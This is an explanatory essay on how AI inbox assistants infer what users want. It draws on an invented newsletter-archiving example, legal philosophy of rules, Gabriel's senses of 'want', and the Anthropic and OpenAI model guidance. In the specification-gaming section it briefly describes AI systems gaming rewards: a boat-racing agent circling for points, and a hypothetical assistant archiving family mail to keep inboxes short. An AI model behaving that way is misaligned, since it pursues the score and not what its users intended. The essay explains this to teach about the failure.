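# Inferring what a user wants from incomplete context

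## An inbox assistant and the terms needed to discuss it

A personal AI assistant is a program that acts for someone. It reads their mail and calendar, drafts replies, moves messages and sometimes pays their bills. The person gives it short instructions, which rarely cover every case it will meet. The assistant has to fill in the rest using the information it has about people in general and this person in particular, which never includes everything that matters. Inferring what a user wants from incomplete context is the problem of how the assistant should fill these gaps, and what it should do when it can't fill them reliably.

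Suppose a user tells such an assistant to "clear out the marketing mail". The assistant archives every message with an unsubscribe link, removing it from the inbox without deleting it. Most of these messages are advertising, but some are newsletters that the user pays for. The user would never have called the newsletters marketing and has no particular reason to look for them in the archive.

This example is invented, but milder errors of the same sort do happen. In *Why Can’t AI Empty My Inbox?*, Newport describes handing an overrun email address to Cora, a tool that leaves only the messages that need a reply in the inbox and summarises the rest in a briefing twice a day. He thought it did a good job overall but found it "sometimes overzealous" because it filtered out messages that it should have left alone. He could find them in the briefings, and nothing urgent came to that address, so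 the errors did little harm. Someone who skipped the briefings might not have known about the errors.

### The assistants now doing this work

Three large companies released assistants of this kind in 2026: Meta released Muse on September 8, OpenAI released Dots on September 29 and Anthropic released Claude Duet on October 21 (Shao, 2026, *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*). According to Meta's chief executive, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent by October 21, and about a quarter of them used it on any given day. Duet is smaller, and Anthropic's *Claude Duet* page offers it as a research preview with a waiting list. The page describes an agent that briefs the user each morning, drafts next steps and asks for approval "when it matters". All three assistants can work in the background without a new request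 each time.

In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026), a regular user of AI agents, describes what he delegates to them. He runs Muse, Dots and Duet side by side, and each sends him a morning summary of the overnight news and the main items in his inbox. In Muse he has also built a page that keeps a running checklist of the messages he has to answer, with any deadlines, and tracks the replies he is waiting for. He always turns down the agents' offers of drafts, because he wants to know what they are telling people in his name. At first he still checked the inbox himself, but after a few months he was content to leave the sorting to them.

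Siegler is a technology columnist who tries these products as part of his job, so his habits may not be typical. Still, the task he gave up most easily was sorting, which is also the task in the marketing example. In *Google's guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types of AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Blake Barnes, who runs Gmail at Google, says that people differ in what they would want a perfect email assistant to do.

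Newsletter publishers have a stake in how inbox assistants sort email. In *The AI-driven newsletter apocalypse is coming*, Werdmuller (2026) recalls that publishers took to email because it reached subscribers without a social media algorithm in between, and because those subscribers were more likely than other readers to pay. He now expects newsletters to decline, and attributes falling open rates to both AI-run inboxes and readers losing interest, without trying to separate the two causes.

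### Why paid newsletters and advertisements look alike

Besides its visible text, an email contains header fields meant for mail software, such as the sender, recipient and date. One of these fields, List-Unsubscribe, holds an address or link for leaving a mailing list. Neufeld and Baer (1998) proposed it in *The Use of URLs as Meta-Syntax for Core Mail List Commands*, along with fields for joining a list, getting help with it, posting to it and finding its archive. The fields were meant for all kinds of mailing lists, including ones where members write to each other. The standard allows only lists, not individual users, to generate them. Software can therefore use a List-Unsubscribe header to recognize that a message came through a list, but not to determine whether the message is meant to sell anything.

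Software has already got users into trouble with this header. As Levine and Herkula (2017), in *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers*, explain, anti-spam programs often fetched every link in a message's headers automatically. When one of those links was an unsubscribe link, fetching it could remove the reader from the list, and the sender had no mechanical way to tell the program's request from a person's. Senders protected their readers by adding a web page with a confirmation button, on the theory that a person would press the button and a program would not. (An assistant that can read web pages and press buttons defeats that safeguard.)

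Levine and Herkula's remedy was a second header containing the fixed text `List-Unsubscribe=One-Click`. Mail software that finds this header can send the server a type of request that a program merely fetching links would not send, and the server then removes the reader from the list without further questions. The standard forbids mail software to do this without the user's consent, but it doesn't specify when or how to obtain that consent. It therefore doesn't settle whether "clear out the marketing mail" amounts to consent to leave any particular list. The assistant in the example only archives mail, which the user can reverse.

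These headers were optional until February 2024, when Google and Yahoo began to require them of bulk senders. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require them on "marketing messages and subscribed messages" from anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Yahoo's *Sender Requirements & Recommendations* use the same two categories. A shoe shop's sale announcement and an issue of a paid newsletter therefore need the same headers. Google counts all the mail from one primary domain together, so the rule covers even a writer with 300 readers if the newsletter goes out from the domain of a big publishing platform.

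Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* limits the one-click requirement to marketing and promotional messages and exempts transactional ones, such as password resets and reservation confirmations. It doesn't specify which category a paid newsletter belongs to, and Google says recipients determine whether a message is promotional or transactional. Yahoo has a similar exemption and also declines to specify which mail needs an unsubscribe link. Google has been rejecting more non-compliant mail since November 2025, but if a sender leaves out the one-click unsubscribe header, Google only withholds help with delivery problems. The requirements that Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* set in May 2025 for high-volume senders to Outlook.com concern authentication, meaning proof that a message comes from the domain it names.

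Publishers who want to reach their subscribers have good reason to include the header, even if they aren't sure they have to. Google and Yahoo want senders to keep spam complaints below 0.3 percent of messages, and Levine and Herkula point out that readers who can't easily leave a list will report it as junk instead. If anything, the header suggests a conscientious sender, so it is poor evidence that the reader wants the message gone.

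The newsletter differs from the advertisement in that the user paid for it, but none of the header fields above has a place for that fact. It may show up on a card statement, in an account on the publisher's website, or in a receipt that reached the same mailbox eleven months ago. The assistant would still have to match the receipt to the newsletter, because Google advises senders to use different addresses for receipts and promotional mail, and a publisher who follows that advice may well send its issues from a third address.

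A current assistant can read the message itself and doesn't need to rely on a header. Reading the message lets it distinguish a discount code from an essay. This helps less with a trade newsletter that opens with a page of sponsors' notices, or with two similar market commentaries, one that costs the user $300 a year and one sent free by a broker who wants their business. A publisher may also send a subscriber both paid issues and an offer of gift subscriptions, using the same address and typeface.

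### Where US law draws the line

American law has had to deal with the same confusion, and it sorts mail largely by the relationship between sender and recipient. The U.S. Congress, in the *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003*, defined a commercial message as one whose "primary purpose" is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service. It then excluded what it called a "transactional or relationship message". A message qualifies for the exclusion if its primary purpose is any of the following:

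- to complete or confirm a transaction that the recipient has agreed to;
- to give warranty, recall or safety information about something the recipient uses or has bought;
- to report changes or balances on a continuing subscription, membership, account or loan;
- to give information about the recipient's job or a related benefit plan;
- to deliver goods or services that the recipient is entitled to under a transaction already agreed.

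An issue of a paid newsletter belongs under the last item. The reader bought a run of issues, and the email is the delivery.

The definition does not mention newsletters, so a number of senders asked the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress had told to write the detailed rules, how the Act treated them. The FTC (2005) replied that a periodical sent under a subscription generally counts as transactional or relationship mail, even when it mixes articles with advertising. However, a publication that contains only advertising, such as a catalogue, is commercial even if the recipient signed up for it. A newsletter can also lose its status if advertising outweighs the content far more than a subscriber could reasonably have expected. Without a subscription, the classification depends on how a reasonable recipient would read the subject line and the body.

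So the classification can depend on something that happened before the message was sent. The same issue is a delivery to someone who subscribed, but it may be an advertisement to someone the publisher added to the list uninvited, if a reasonable reader would take promotion to be its main purpose. An assistant that sees only the text can't tell whether its user subscribed.

An assistant should not, though, simply archive whatever the law classes as commercial. The Act regulates senders and leaves recipients free to archive anything. Its test for newsletters requires a subscription but doesn't mention payment, so a free newsletter that someone joined for a one-off discount can count as relationship mail even if they consider it clutter. The FTC also rejected a test based on the sender's intentions, partly because nobody can prove what a sender intended, and asked instead how a reasonable recipient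 would understand the message. That standard is sensible for a rule covering millions of mailboxes, but an assistant serves one person, whose idea of marketing may be unusual.

### The invented inbox and five terms

The invented user in this example receives 1,000 bulk messages a month, all with an unsubscribe header. Of these, 960 are marketing that the user does not want. The other 40 are issues of paid subscriptions, roughly the number from one weekday newsletter and four weeklies, and the user wants to keep all of them. Real inboxes also hold free newsletters that people half want and offers from shops they like, but the example leaves these out so that each message has a definite right answer.

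The *user* is the person the assistant acts for, called the principal in legal and economic writing. In the example, the user is the owner of the inbox. The publishers and shops that write to it are not users, regardless of what they want the assistant to do.

A *preference* is a person's ranking of some outcomes above others, whether or not they have ever stated it. The owner of the invented inbox would rather lose only the advertisements than lose the 40 issues too. They have probably never said so, because nobody was about to remove the issues until they gave the instruction.

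A *rule* specifies an action to take whenever a condition holds. "Archive every message that has an unsubscribe header" is a rule. "Clear out the marketing mail" is not quite a rule because it doesn't say how to recognise marketing mail, so the assistant had to supply that condition.

The condition it supplied was a *proxy*, an observable feature used in place of the thing that matters. Here the unsubscribe header stands in for "unwanted". It catches all 960 marketing messages, and 96 percent of the messages it selects are ones the user is glad to lose, but it also catches all 40 paid issues. A record of payment would work better, but that too is a proxy, since people keep paying for newsletters they no longer read.

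*Context* means the facts about the user and the situation that affect which action is right, and it is incomplete when the assistant lacks some of them. In the example, the assistant doesn't know that the user pays for certain newsletters or that the user doesn't count those as marketing. It might discover the first fact by searching old receipts, if it has access to them, but it can only infer the second or ask about it.

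## How a rule can be followed correctly and give the wrong result

The assistant in the example applied its rule correctly, but the user still lost sight of 40 issues they had paid for. A result like this is *correct by rule, wrong in practice* when the case meets the rule's condition and the agent takes the prescribed action, but the action defeats the rule's purpose.

Other faults can also hide mail that a user needs, but they require different fixes. An assistant might misread the facts, for example by treating a friend's email as bulk mail because it contains a pasted newsletter with an unsubscribe link, even though the email has no unsubscribe header. It might break the rule by deleting messages it was only allowed to archive. Or the user's purpose might be bad. A user who tells the assistant to archive every letter from the tax office, to avoid thinking about a debt, gets what they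 intended and is worse off for it. The newsletter case has none of these faults. Reading the headers more carefully or following the rule more strictly would archive the same 40 issues again, and there is nothing wrong with wanting fewer advertisements.

### Aristotle's lawmaker and Wittgenstein's dice

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle treats this as a problem about law. He argues that laws have to be general, but that on some subjects no general statement is right in every case. The lawmaker therefore chooses a rule that is usually right, knowing it will sometimes be wrong. When the rule gives the wrong result, Aristotle says, a judge should correct it by deciding what the lawmaker would have said if he had been present. He calls this correction *equity* and compares it to the lead measuring strip that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone.

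He blames neither the law nor the lawmaker for the error, because human affairs are too irregular for general statements to fit them. That excuse suits a lawmaker who had no better wording available, but it applies less well to the header rule, since an assistant with access to the user's receipts could have found a condition closer to the rule's purpose.

Aristotle's test also applies to the inbox. The right result depends on what the user would have said about the newsletters if they had been looking at them when they gave the instruction. Presumably they would have said "not those". But the test doesn't supply that answer, so the assistant has to guess it from the same incomplete context that led it to the header rule.

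Lawmakers at least try to foresee cases, but most people who give everyday instructions don't. Wittgenstein (1953) gives an example in *Philosophical Investigations*. Someone asks him to show the children a game, he teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person objects that they didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when they gave the order, and he plainly expects the answer no. People can mean something that rules out a case they have never considered, so objecting afterwards doesn't necessarily mean they have changed their minds.

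Wittgenstein makes the remark while discussing the word "game", which covers chess, tennis and patience although no single feature is common to them all. He argues that nobody has drawn a boundary around the concept, though anyone may draw one for a special purpose. If someone else drew a sharp boundary, he could not acknowledge it as the one he had always had in mind, because he had none in mind. "Marketing mail" also lacks a sharp boundary. A user who saw the header rule written out might agree that it resembled what they meant but deny that it was the same. Even close questioning beforehand might not have produced the right boundary, because the user had none in mind.

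### Vehicles, sleepers and guide dogs

Legal philosophers have debated the same difficulty using an invented rule. In a 1957 lecture at Harvard, H. L. A. Hart imagined a ban on taking vehicles into a public park. He said the ban plainly covers a car, but asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. He concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by "a penumbra of debatable cases". In the instruction to clear out the marketing mail, a shoe shop's sale announcement falls in the core, while a trade newsletter that opens with a page of sponsors' notices falls in the penumbra.

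Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, argued that even the core meaning of a rule's words depends on the rule's purpose. He asked whether a ban on vehicles in the park would keep out a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that local patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal there. Fuller thought cars seem an easy case only because a noisy car would defeat the ban's purpose, whether that was quiet or the safety of people walking.

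In an example from Lon Fuller, a statute imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who fell asleep sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. The statute was evidently meant to stop people like the second man, but as worded it applies only to the passenger.

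Lawyers call a rule *over-inclusive* where it covers cases its purpose gives no reason to cover, like the passenger, and *under-inclusive* where it misses cases its purpose gives reason to cover, like the man with the blanket. Frederick Schauer (1991) builds his account of rules on this pair of terms in *Rules and the Rule of Law*. A minimum driving age of sixteen, he points out, excludes some people who would drive responsibly and admits some who won't. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign keeps out a well-behaved guide dog and, read literally, lets in bears and pigs. The header rule is over-inclusive by 40 issues a month. It would also be under-inclusive if sales pitches arrived without the header, but none do in the invented inbox.

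Schauer observes that narrowing a rule usually seems to assert less authority than widening it. Letting the guide dog in, for example, seems a smaller step than using the same sign to turn away a pig. He warns that this impression depends on a view about which mistakes are worse. The impression has some practical basis for an inbox assistant, because a message it leaves alone stays where the user expects to find it, while if it archives a message the rule doesn't cover, it does something nobody requested.

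A rule can give the wrong result even when its language is clear, as Schauer (2008) shows in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. He thinks the truck is a poor example, since someone could deny that a truck fixed to a pedestal is a vehicle. Nobody could deny that the passenger was asleep, because sleep is a physiological state and he was in it. Fuller's examples work only because the words of the rules have a clear meaning apart from the rules' purpose. A bed of poppies planted as a war memorial would not work as an example, because nobody would think it broke a ban on vehicles.

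Courts have faced this problem even with clearly worded statutes. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), the Supreme Court held that a law against obstructing the mail did not apply to an officer who had arrested a mail carrier. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), the majority and the dissent in New York's highest court agreed that the law of wills, taken literally, let Elmer Palmer inherit from the grandfather he had killed, but the majority refused to allow it.

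The unsubscribe header is an even more precise test than "vehicle" or "sleep", because software can establish with certainty whether a message has one. When the assistant substituted the header for "marketing mail", it eliminated the penumbra of unclear cases but did not reduce the over-inclusion. An exact condition may even make the rule look more trustworthy than it is.

### The cost of being right 96 percent of the time

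How much the fault matters depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose an unwanted message left in the inbox does the user 1 unit of harm, and a paid issue they never see does 30. If the assistant does nothing, the 960 marketing messages do 960 units of harm a month. If it archives everything with an unsubscribe header, the marketing messages do no harm, but the 40 lost issues do 40 × 30 = 1,200 units. The user would be better off by 240 units a month if the assistant had left the inbox alone.

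Accuracy, the share of messages the assistant handles correctly, ranks the two policies in the opposite order. The header rule is right 96 percent of the time, and doing nothing is right only 4 percent of the time. Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, however serious it is. Because paid issues are rare, a rule that gets every one of them wrong can still score well. A developer who checked a random sample of 25 messages would expect to find one error and might reasonably think the rule was working.

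If a fraction *p* of the mail consists of paid issues, the average loss per message is 30*p* for archiving everything and 1 − *p* for leaving everything. Archiving is better only when 30*p* is less than 1 − *p*, which means *p* must be below 1/31, or about 3.2 percent. In the invented inbox, *p* is 4 percent, so the header rule is right 96 percent of the time. It would have to be right more than about 96.8 percent of the time to beat doing nothing.

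This comparison depends on the invented figure of 30. With 960 advertisements and 40 issues, the two policies are equally bad when losing an issue is as bad as 960 ÷ 40 = 24 unsorted advertisements. A user who minds a missed issue less than that is better off with the blanket rule than with no sorting. The same may be true of a user who checks the archive often enough to find most of the issues there. The assistant can't tell from the mail alone which kind of user it has.

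### Goodhart's law and specification gaming

Discussions of AI usually bring up proxies in connection with two other failures. Goodhart's law describes one of them. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who formulated it in 1975 when writing about British monetary policy. In its popular form, it holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, a school whose funding depends on exam results may drill its pupils for the exam. The results then rise without the pupils having learned more, so they are no longer a good measure of learning.

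Something like this could happen to the unsubscribe header. If senders learned that assistants archive any email with the header, senders that Google and Yahoo don't require to include it might leave it out, making it a less reliable sign of marketing. In the example, though, the rule failed from the start, without any sender reacting to it, because the header was never equivalent to "unwanted".

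AI researchers use the term *specification gaming* for when a system exploits the wording of its objective. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program got a high score without finishing the race by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly. An inbox assistant would be doing something similar if its developers rewarded it for short inboxes and it learned to archive letters from the user's family. Such a system searches for whatever scores well, which leads it to high-scoring behavior that its developers didn't intend. The assistant in the earlier example, by contrast, just checks each message for a header, and would keep doing so even if nobody ever scored its work.

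This affects which fix to choose. To return the newsletters to the inbox, the assistant needs a better condition, or some freedom to depart from the one it has. Developers can protect a measure by keeping it secret or changing it often, and they can make an objective harder to exploit, but neither would help here.

### Adding exceptions

An obvious way to improve the condition is to add exceptions to the rule. Suppose the assistant can search the user's receipts and spares every sender the user has paid. All 40 issues are kept, but so is the advertising from every shop where the user has bought something. If that accounts for 200 of the 960 advertisements, the loss from the rule's mistakes falls from 1,200 a month to 200, while its accuracy falls from 96 percent to 80.

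Even a partial list of exceptions can beat doing nothing. It needs to rescue only nine of the 40 issues, since the loss from the other 31 would then be 930. Sparing the weekday newsletter alone would be more than enough. Exceptions work well here because the mistakes come in a few batches, one for each publication. They help less with mistakes about single messages, such as a notice that a subscription payment has failed, or a recall of a child's car seat that the maker sends through its marketing system.

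People have long disputed whether such a list could ever be complete. Schauer reports that Hart came to believe legal rules are always subject to exceptions, and that nobody can specify the grounds for those exceptions in advance. Schauer thinks this isn't a necessary feature of rules, because a legal system can close the list and accept some bad results to keep judges, bureaucrats and police officers from rewriting a rule whenever they believe they see a better outcome. But closing the list doesn't make a case like the car-seat recall any easier to foresee.

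Long lists also introduce errors. Schauer (1988), in *Formalism*, compares the plain ban on vehicles with a monstrous version. The second ban depends on whether a vehicle's greatest horizontal and vertical perimeters add up to more than sixty-eight feet six inches or a figure derived from the largest American passenger cars of the previous year, whichever is less. It leaves no more room for interpretation than the plain ban, but the person applying it is much more likely to get it wrong. Software can do the arithmetic, so an assistant would tend to make its errors when matching receipts to senders. If it failed to match one weekly, the four lost issues would add 120 a month.

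### Attaching the reason

The other fix is to give the assistant the reason along with the rule, as in "Archive messages with an unsubscribe header, because I don't want advertising in my inbox." The assistant can then see that a paid essay is not advertising and leave it in the inbox. Fuller would have a judge consider the rule's purpose in the same way when deciding the case of the sleeping passenger. Giving the reason also works for cases that nobody listed, including the car-seat recall.

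Schauer uses an example to test whether a rule's wording should give way to its purpose. Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park to preserve quiet, and wants quiet because it adds to the residents' pleasure. A woman who grew up there has won six Olympic gold medals and is coming home with a popular President, who cannot walk. The park is the only suitable place for their motorcade. Keeping the motorcade out would preserve quiet but deprive the residents of pleasure, the reason the town wanted quiet. Schauer argues that if the wording should give way to the purpose, then by the same logic the purpose should give way to the deeper one behind it, and so on with no obvious place to stop.

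A user might ask an assistant to archive emails from shops because they don't want advertising, presumably because it buries the messages they care about. If a shop then announces a sale on the coat they have been waiting for all winter, the stated reason supports archiving the email, but the reason behind it supports leaving it in the inbox.

A reason can give the wrong result just as a rule can, but this regress doesn't cancel the improvement from looking one step past a rule to its reason. For the 40 newsletters, one step is enough. Schauer allows in a footnote that a system may consult the purpose behind a rule's wording and go no deeper, in which case the purpose itself functions as a rule.

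His more troublesome objection is that an agent who sets a rule aside whenever following it wouldn't serve the reason behind it would reach the same decisions with the reason alone. The rule has become a rule of thumb, and somebody has to determine what the reason is and whether following the rule serves it in each case. The town might have banned vehicles for the sake of quiet, clean air or safety, and without an authoritative statement one answer is as correct as another. Likewise, a user who wants less marketing mail may be tired of clutter, trying to spend less, or trying not to read at work. In the last case, the paid newsletters should go too. A reason therefore helps only if it is the user's own. If the assistant has guessed it, the guess can be wrong in the same way as the guess that produced the header rule.

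### When an imperfect rule is still worth following

Schauer defends rules in *Formalism* while conceding that they "doom decisionmaking to mediocrity", because they block access to facts that might lead to the best result in a particular case. In return, rules can make decisions predictable if people can tell what falls under a rule, trust whoever applies it to agree about what it covers, and know that everything under it will be treated the same way.

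Under the rule "Archive anything with an unsubscribe link", a user can predict what will happen to a message and check afterwards whether the assistant did it, without knowing how the assistant reasons. The rule also takes little compute, since an ordinary mail program can apply it without a language model. If the condition becomes "marketing that this user wouldn't want", the user can predict the result only by predicting the assistant's opinion.

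In his 1991 article, Schauer puts less weight on predictability, which he thinks people often overstate, and more on the mistakes agents make when free to use their judgment. A police officer who may ignore a rule whenever the result seems unjust will sometimes be wrong about what is just. The proper comparison is between the errors that come from following the rule and the errors that come from trying to avoid them, each weighted by its frequency and harm. Schauer asks whether it could be immoral to prefer a procedure that will probably make six mistakes in a thousand to one that will probably make ten. It could not if the mistakes are equally serious, even though anyone can point to one of the six and call it avoidable. In the inbox they are not equally serious, since six lost issues count as 180 units of harm and ten leftover advertisements count as 10.

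We can use the same weighting to work out when the assistant should use its judgment. Suppose it reads every message and misjudges a fraction *e* of the advertisements and the same fraction of the paid issues. Its expected cost is 960*e* + 1,200*e* = 2,160*e* a month.

| Policy | Paid issues lost | Advertisements left | Messages handled correctly | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything | 0 | 960 | 4% | 960 |
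| Archive everything with the header | 40 | 0 | 96% | 1,200 |
| Archive by header, but spare any sender the user has paid | 0 | 200 | 80% | 200 |
| Toss a coin for each message | 20 | 480 | 50% | 1,080 |
| Judge each message, with 10% errors | 4 | 96 | 90% | 216 |
| Judge each message, with 5% errors | 2 | 48 | 95% | 108 |

In this inbox, a coin toss would do better than the bare header rule. The rule with the exception is much harder to beat. Judgment does better only if its error rate is below 200 ÷ 2,160, about 9.3 percent, not counting the expense of having a model read 1,000 messages.

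A capable model may well have an error rate below 9.3 percent on ordinary mail, but its errors are unlikely to be spread evenly across types of mail. Advertisements are mostly easy to recognise, but paid issues can look like free ones. An assistant that misjudged 2 percent of the advertisements and 20 percent of the paid issues would be right about 97 percent of the mail, yet it would cost the user about 259 a month, more than the rule with the exception would. Agents also don't always know their own error rates. Schauer thinks it reasonable for a decision-maker to limit her own discretion in advance for fear of underestimating her error rate.

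He also describes a middle course that he believes American judges often take, which is to follow the rule unless a quick look turns up something plainly wrong with the result. Critics reply that nobody can rule out a good reason to depart from a rule without examining all the reasons. Schauer answers, tentatively, that a quick look may be enough. An assistant could archive emails by header unless the subject line mentioned a recall or a failed payment. This check would take little effort and would catch some of the individual cases that a list of exceptions misses. It would do little for the newsletters, because the assistant wouldn't find the receipt by glancing at the message.

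Schauer's remaining argument is about authority. He says that even if the present Congress could improve the Constitution by rewriting it, it wouldn't follow that Congress should be allowed to. Rules divide the work between those who make them and those who apply them, and he sees little or no role for them where a single decision-maker does everything. The assistant supplied the header condition itself, so it can't excuse the lost newsletters as obedience to the user. But if the user had written a rule that the assistant must never archive anything from the bank, an assistant that broke it to clear away a credit card advertisement would be making a decision the user had kept for themselves, even if it was right about the advertisement.

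## What it means to say that a user wants something

Each repair to the header rule depended on something the user wanted, such as keeping the newsletters or seeing less advertising. But people use "want" in several senses. What a user asks for, what they mean and what they habitually do can all differ, and all three may be bad for them.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six goals that developers could give an AI system. It could do what a person instructs, what they intend by the instruction, what their behaviour shows they prefer, what they would want if they were rational and informed, what is in their interest, or what it morally ought to do by the standards of the individual or society. Gabriel writes about AI in general but mostly considers one person with one agent, which is also the inbox assistant's situation.

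His last goal, moral values, matters most when a request affects other people, which a request about a newsletter hardly does. But an inbox assistant needs a category he omits, the *stated preference*, which is what someone says they would like without telling anyone to act on it.

### A weekly that nobody opens

So far every message in the invented inbox has had a definite right answer. Suppose the user also subscribes to a fifth weekly, which costs $120 a year and renews in two weeks. They paid for the full year and have received 50 issues without opening one. In the spring they told the assistant that they really wanted to get to it when work calmed down. They have set a budget of $40 a month for subscriptions and are spending $46, and dropping the weekly would bring that down to $36. Now they tell the assistant, "Cancel the subscriptions I don't use."

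| Sense of "want" | What the assistant should do with the weekly |
|---|---|
| Literal instruction | Cancel it, because the user doesn't use it |
| Intention | Cancel it if the user means to get under budget; keep it if they mean to drop subscriptions they have forgotten |
| Preference shown in behaviour | Keep it, judging by the payment; cancel it, judging by the 50 unopened issues |
| Stated preference | Keep it, at least until work calms down |
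| Informed preference | Do what the user would choose after seeing the figures, which the assistant has to guess |
| Interest | Cancel it if the $120 matters more to their life than the reading would; otherwise keep it |

The literal instruction gives the clearest answer, but few people would want an assistant to always work that way. Gabriel reports fairly clear agreement among technical researchers that AI systems shouldn't follow instructions extremely literally, and he cites King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got what he asked for. An assistant that took the instruction about subscriptions literally would also cancel an online backup service from which the user has never had to restore a file.

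The intention is harder to act on because it may be incomplete. Gabriel draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who treats intentions as parts of larger plans that people fill in as they go. The user may have planned to save money without deciding which subscriptions to cancel. If so, the user has no finished intention about the weekly for the assistant to discover, much as Wittgenstein's speaker had never thought about dice.

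Considering the user's interest doesn't give a simple answer either. Gabriel notes that most accounts of well-being include several goods, among them security, education and autonomy. Education is a reason to keep the weekly, financial security is a reason to cancel it, and autonomy is a reason to let the user decide.

### Why behaviour doesn't settle the matter

A preference is a ranking of outcomes, so behaviour and statements are two kinds of evidence for it. Some economists instead treated choice as the preference itself. On their view, someone who takes one thing when another was available has *revealed* a preference for the first. This view is appealing because anyone can observe choices, and people who say they love documentaries may watch something else every night.

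The economist Amartya Sen criticised this view in *Rational Fools* (1977). He argued that if preferring something just means choosing it, then anyone who chooses consistently, egoist or altruist, will appear to be maximising their own utility. This appearance follows from the definition, so we can't learn from it why they chose or whether the choice did them any good.

Sen also distinguished two reasons for helping others. If knowing that someone is being tortured makes you ill, you act out of *sympathy*, and stopping the torture makes you better off. If knowing about it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you act out of *commitment*, and may knowingly choose what is worse for you. A user might pay for the weekly out of commitment, to keep its reporters employed, and never have planned to read it, so the 50 unopened issues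 would be no reason to cancel.

Sen's broader complaint was that economists expected a single ranking to describe what a person chooses, represent their welfare and summarise their view of what ought to happen. He proposed that people also rank their own preference rankings. A user who hopes to read the weekly may admit that they prefer other things every morning and still wish that they didn't. Their hope is therefore more than a bad forecast of what they will read, though an assistant that kept renewing subscriptions because of such wishes could cost them a lot of money.

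Gabriel adds that people prefer things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction or because they discount the future steeply, and that they adapt their preferences to what they can get. He quotes Sen's later remark that a person with "very little opportunities, and rather little hope" may become reconciled to deprivation. In a milder case, someone overwhelmed by email for years may have stopped trying to read anything long, and an assistant that learned from their clicks would help them keep avoiding long messages.

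*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough. Behaviour is still useful evidence. It is often the only evidence available when the assistant has to act, and Gabriel counts this availability in its favour.

### Conditions that nobody states

In July 2026, Xiao Ma reported that he asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to email three lawyers for quotes and found all three in the same email thread. This satisfied the literal instruction, because each lawyer got an email asking for a quote. No word in the request was vague in the way that "marketing" is vague.

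The client took for granted that each lawyer would get a separate message. People who ask for several quotes generally want to compare them, and a lawyer who can see who else was asked may price the work differently or decline to bid. A lawyer who replies to all also shows their price to the others. A client might not think to mention any of this, because most people who have hired a professional would assume it.

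The condition comes from the rest of the user's plan, not from the grammar of the sentence. Emailing the lawyers is one step towards hiring one of them on good terms, so the assistant should do it in a way that doesn't interfere with comparing them and bargaining later. "Email three friends about dinner on Friday" has much the same form, but a single thread is usually best there because the friends have to agree on a time.

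The philosopher John Searle argued in *Literal Meaning* (1978) that nobody could write a full list of such conditions. He imagined ordering a hamburger and getting it encased in a block of solid plastic. The order didn't rule this out, and adding a condition that did would still allow a hamburger a mile wide. People understand each other's orders because they share knowledge about restaurants and eating that none of them has put into words. Gabriel similarly suggests that, for an AI, grasping the intention behind an instruction may require a complete model of human language and interaction, including the institutions and practices that give terms their implied meaning.

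Today's language models have learned much of that knowledge from text, and most could probably explain why a client should approach lawyers separately if someone asked. Applying this knowledge when nobody has raised the question is harder. The request "Cancel the subscriptions I don't use" also has unstated conditions. The assistant should presumably stop a subscription from renewing but leave the user the two weeks they have already paid for, and it shouldn't close an account that also holds books the user has bought.

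### How Anthropic and OpenAI tell models to read requests

The companies that build these assistants publish their own guidance on the subject. Anthropic uses a long document that it calls a constitution to train its Claude models, and Anthropic published the current version on January 21, 2026. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, its lead authors, list five things about a request that Claude has to attend to:

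- *immediate desires*, the specific outcome the user is asking for, which Claude should interpret "neither too literally nor too liberally";
- *final goals*, the deeper aims behind the request;
- *background desiderata*, standards that the user might not mention even when describing those aims;
- *autonomy*, the user's right to decide matters within their own life;
- *wellbeing*, including the user's long-term flourishing.

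A request can be read too literally or too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new content, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal. A user's final goals can justify telling them about a problem without justifying fixing it. If Claude notices a second bug while fixing the first, it should point out the second but need not fix it.

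The lawyers' separate emails are an example of a background desideratum. Asking the client what they were trying to achieve would not have been enough to reveal it, because "I want to hire a lawyer at a fair price" is a complete answer that doesn't mention email threads.

Askell and Carlsmith also warn against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. They tell Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but they count needless clarifying questions on simple tasks as a fault. They expect Claude to balance the five considerations and don't rank them. This is workable for the essay. With the weekly, the immediate desire and the budget favour cancelling, but a user who still hopes to read it might well count keeping it as a background condition, so the case seems ambiguous enough for Claude to ask.

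OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants models to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and to understand intentions and values well enough to use judgment where the instructions don't cover a case, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says the revised Spec's subsection "consider context carefully" explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what people intend and prefer. The user's remark in the spring about getting to the weekly is evidence of this kind.

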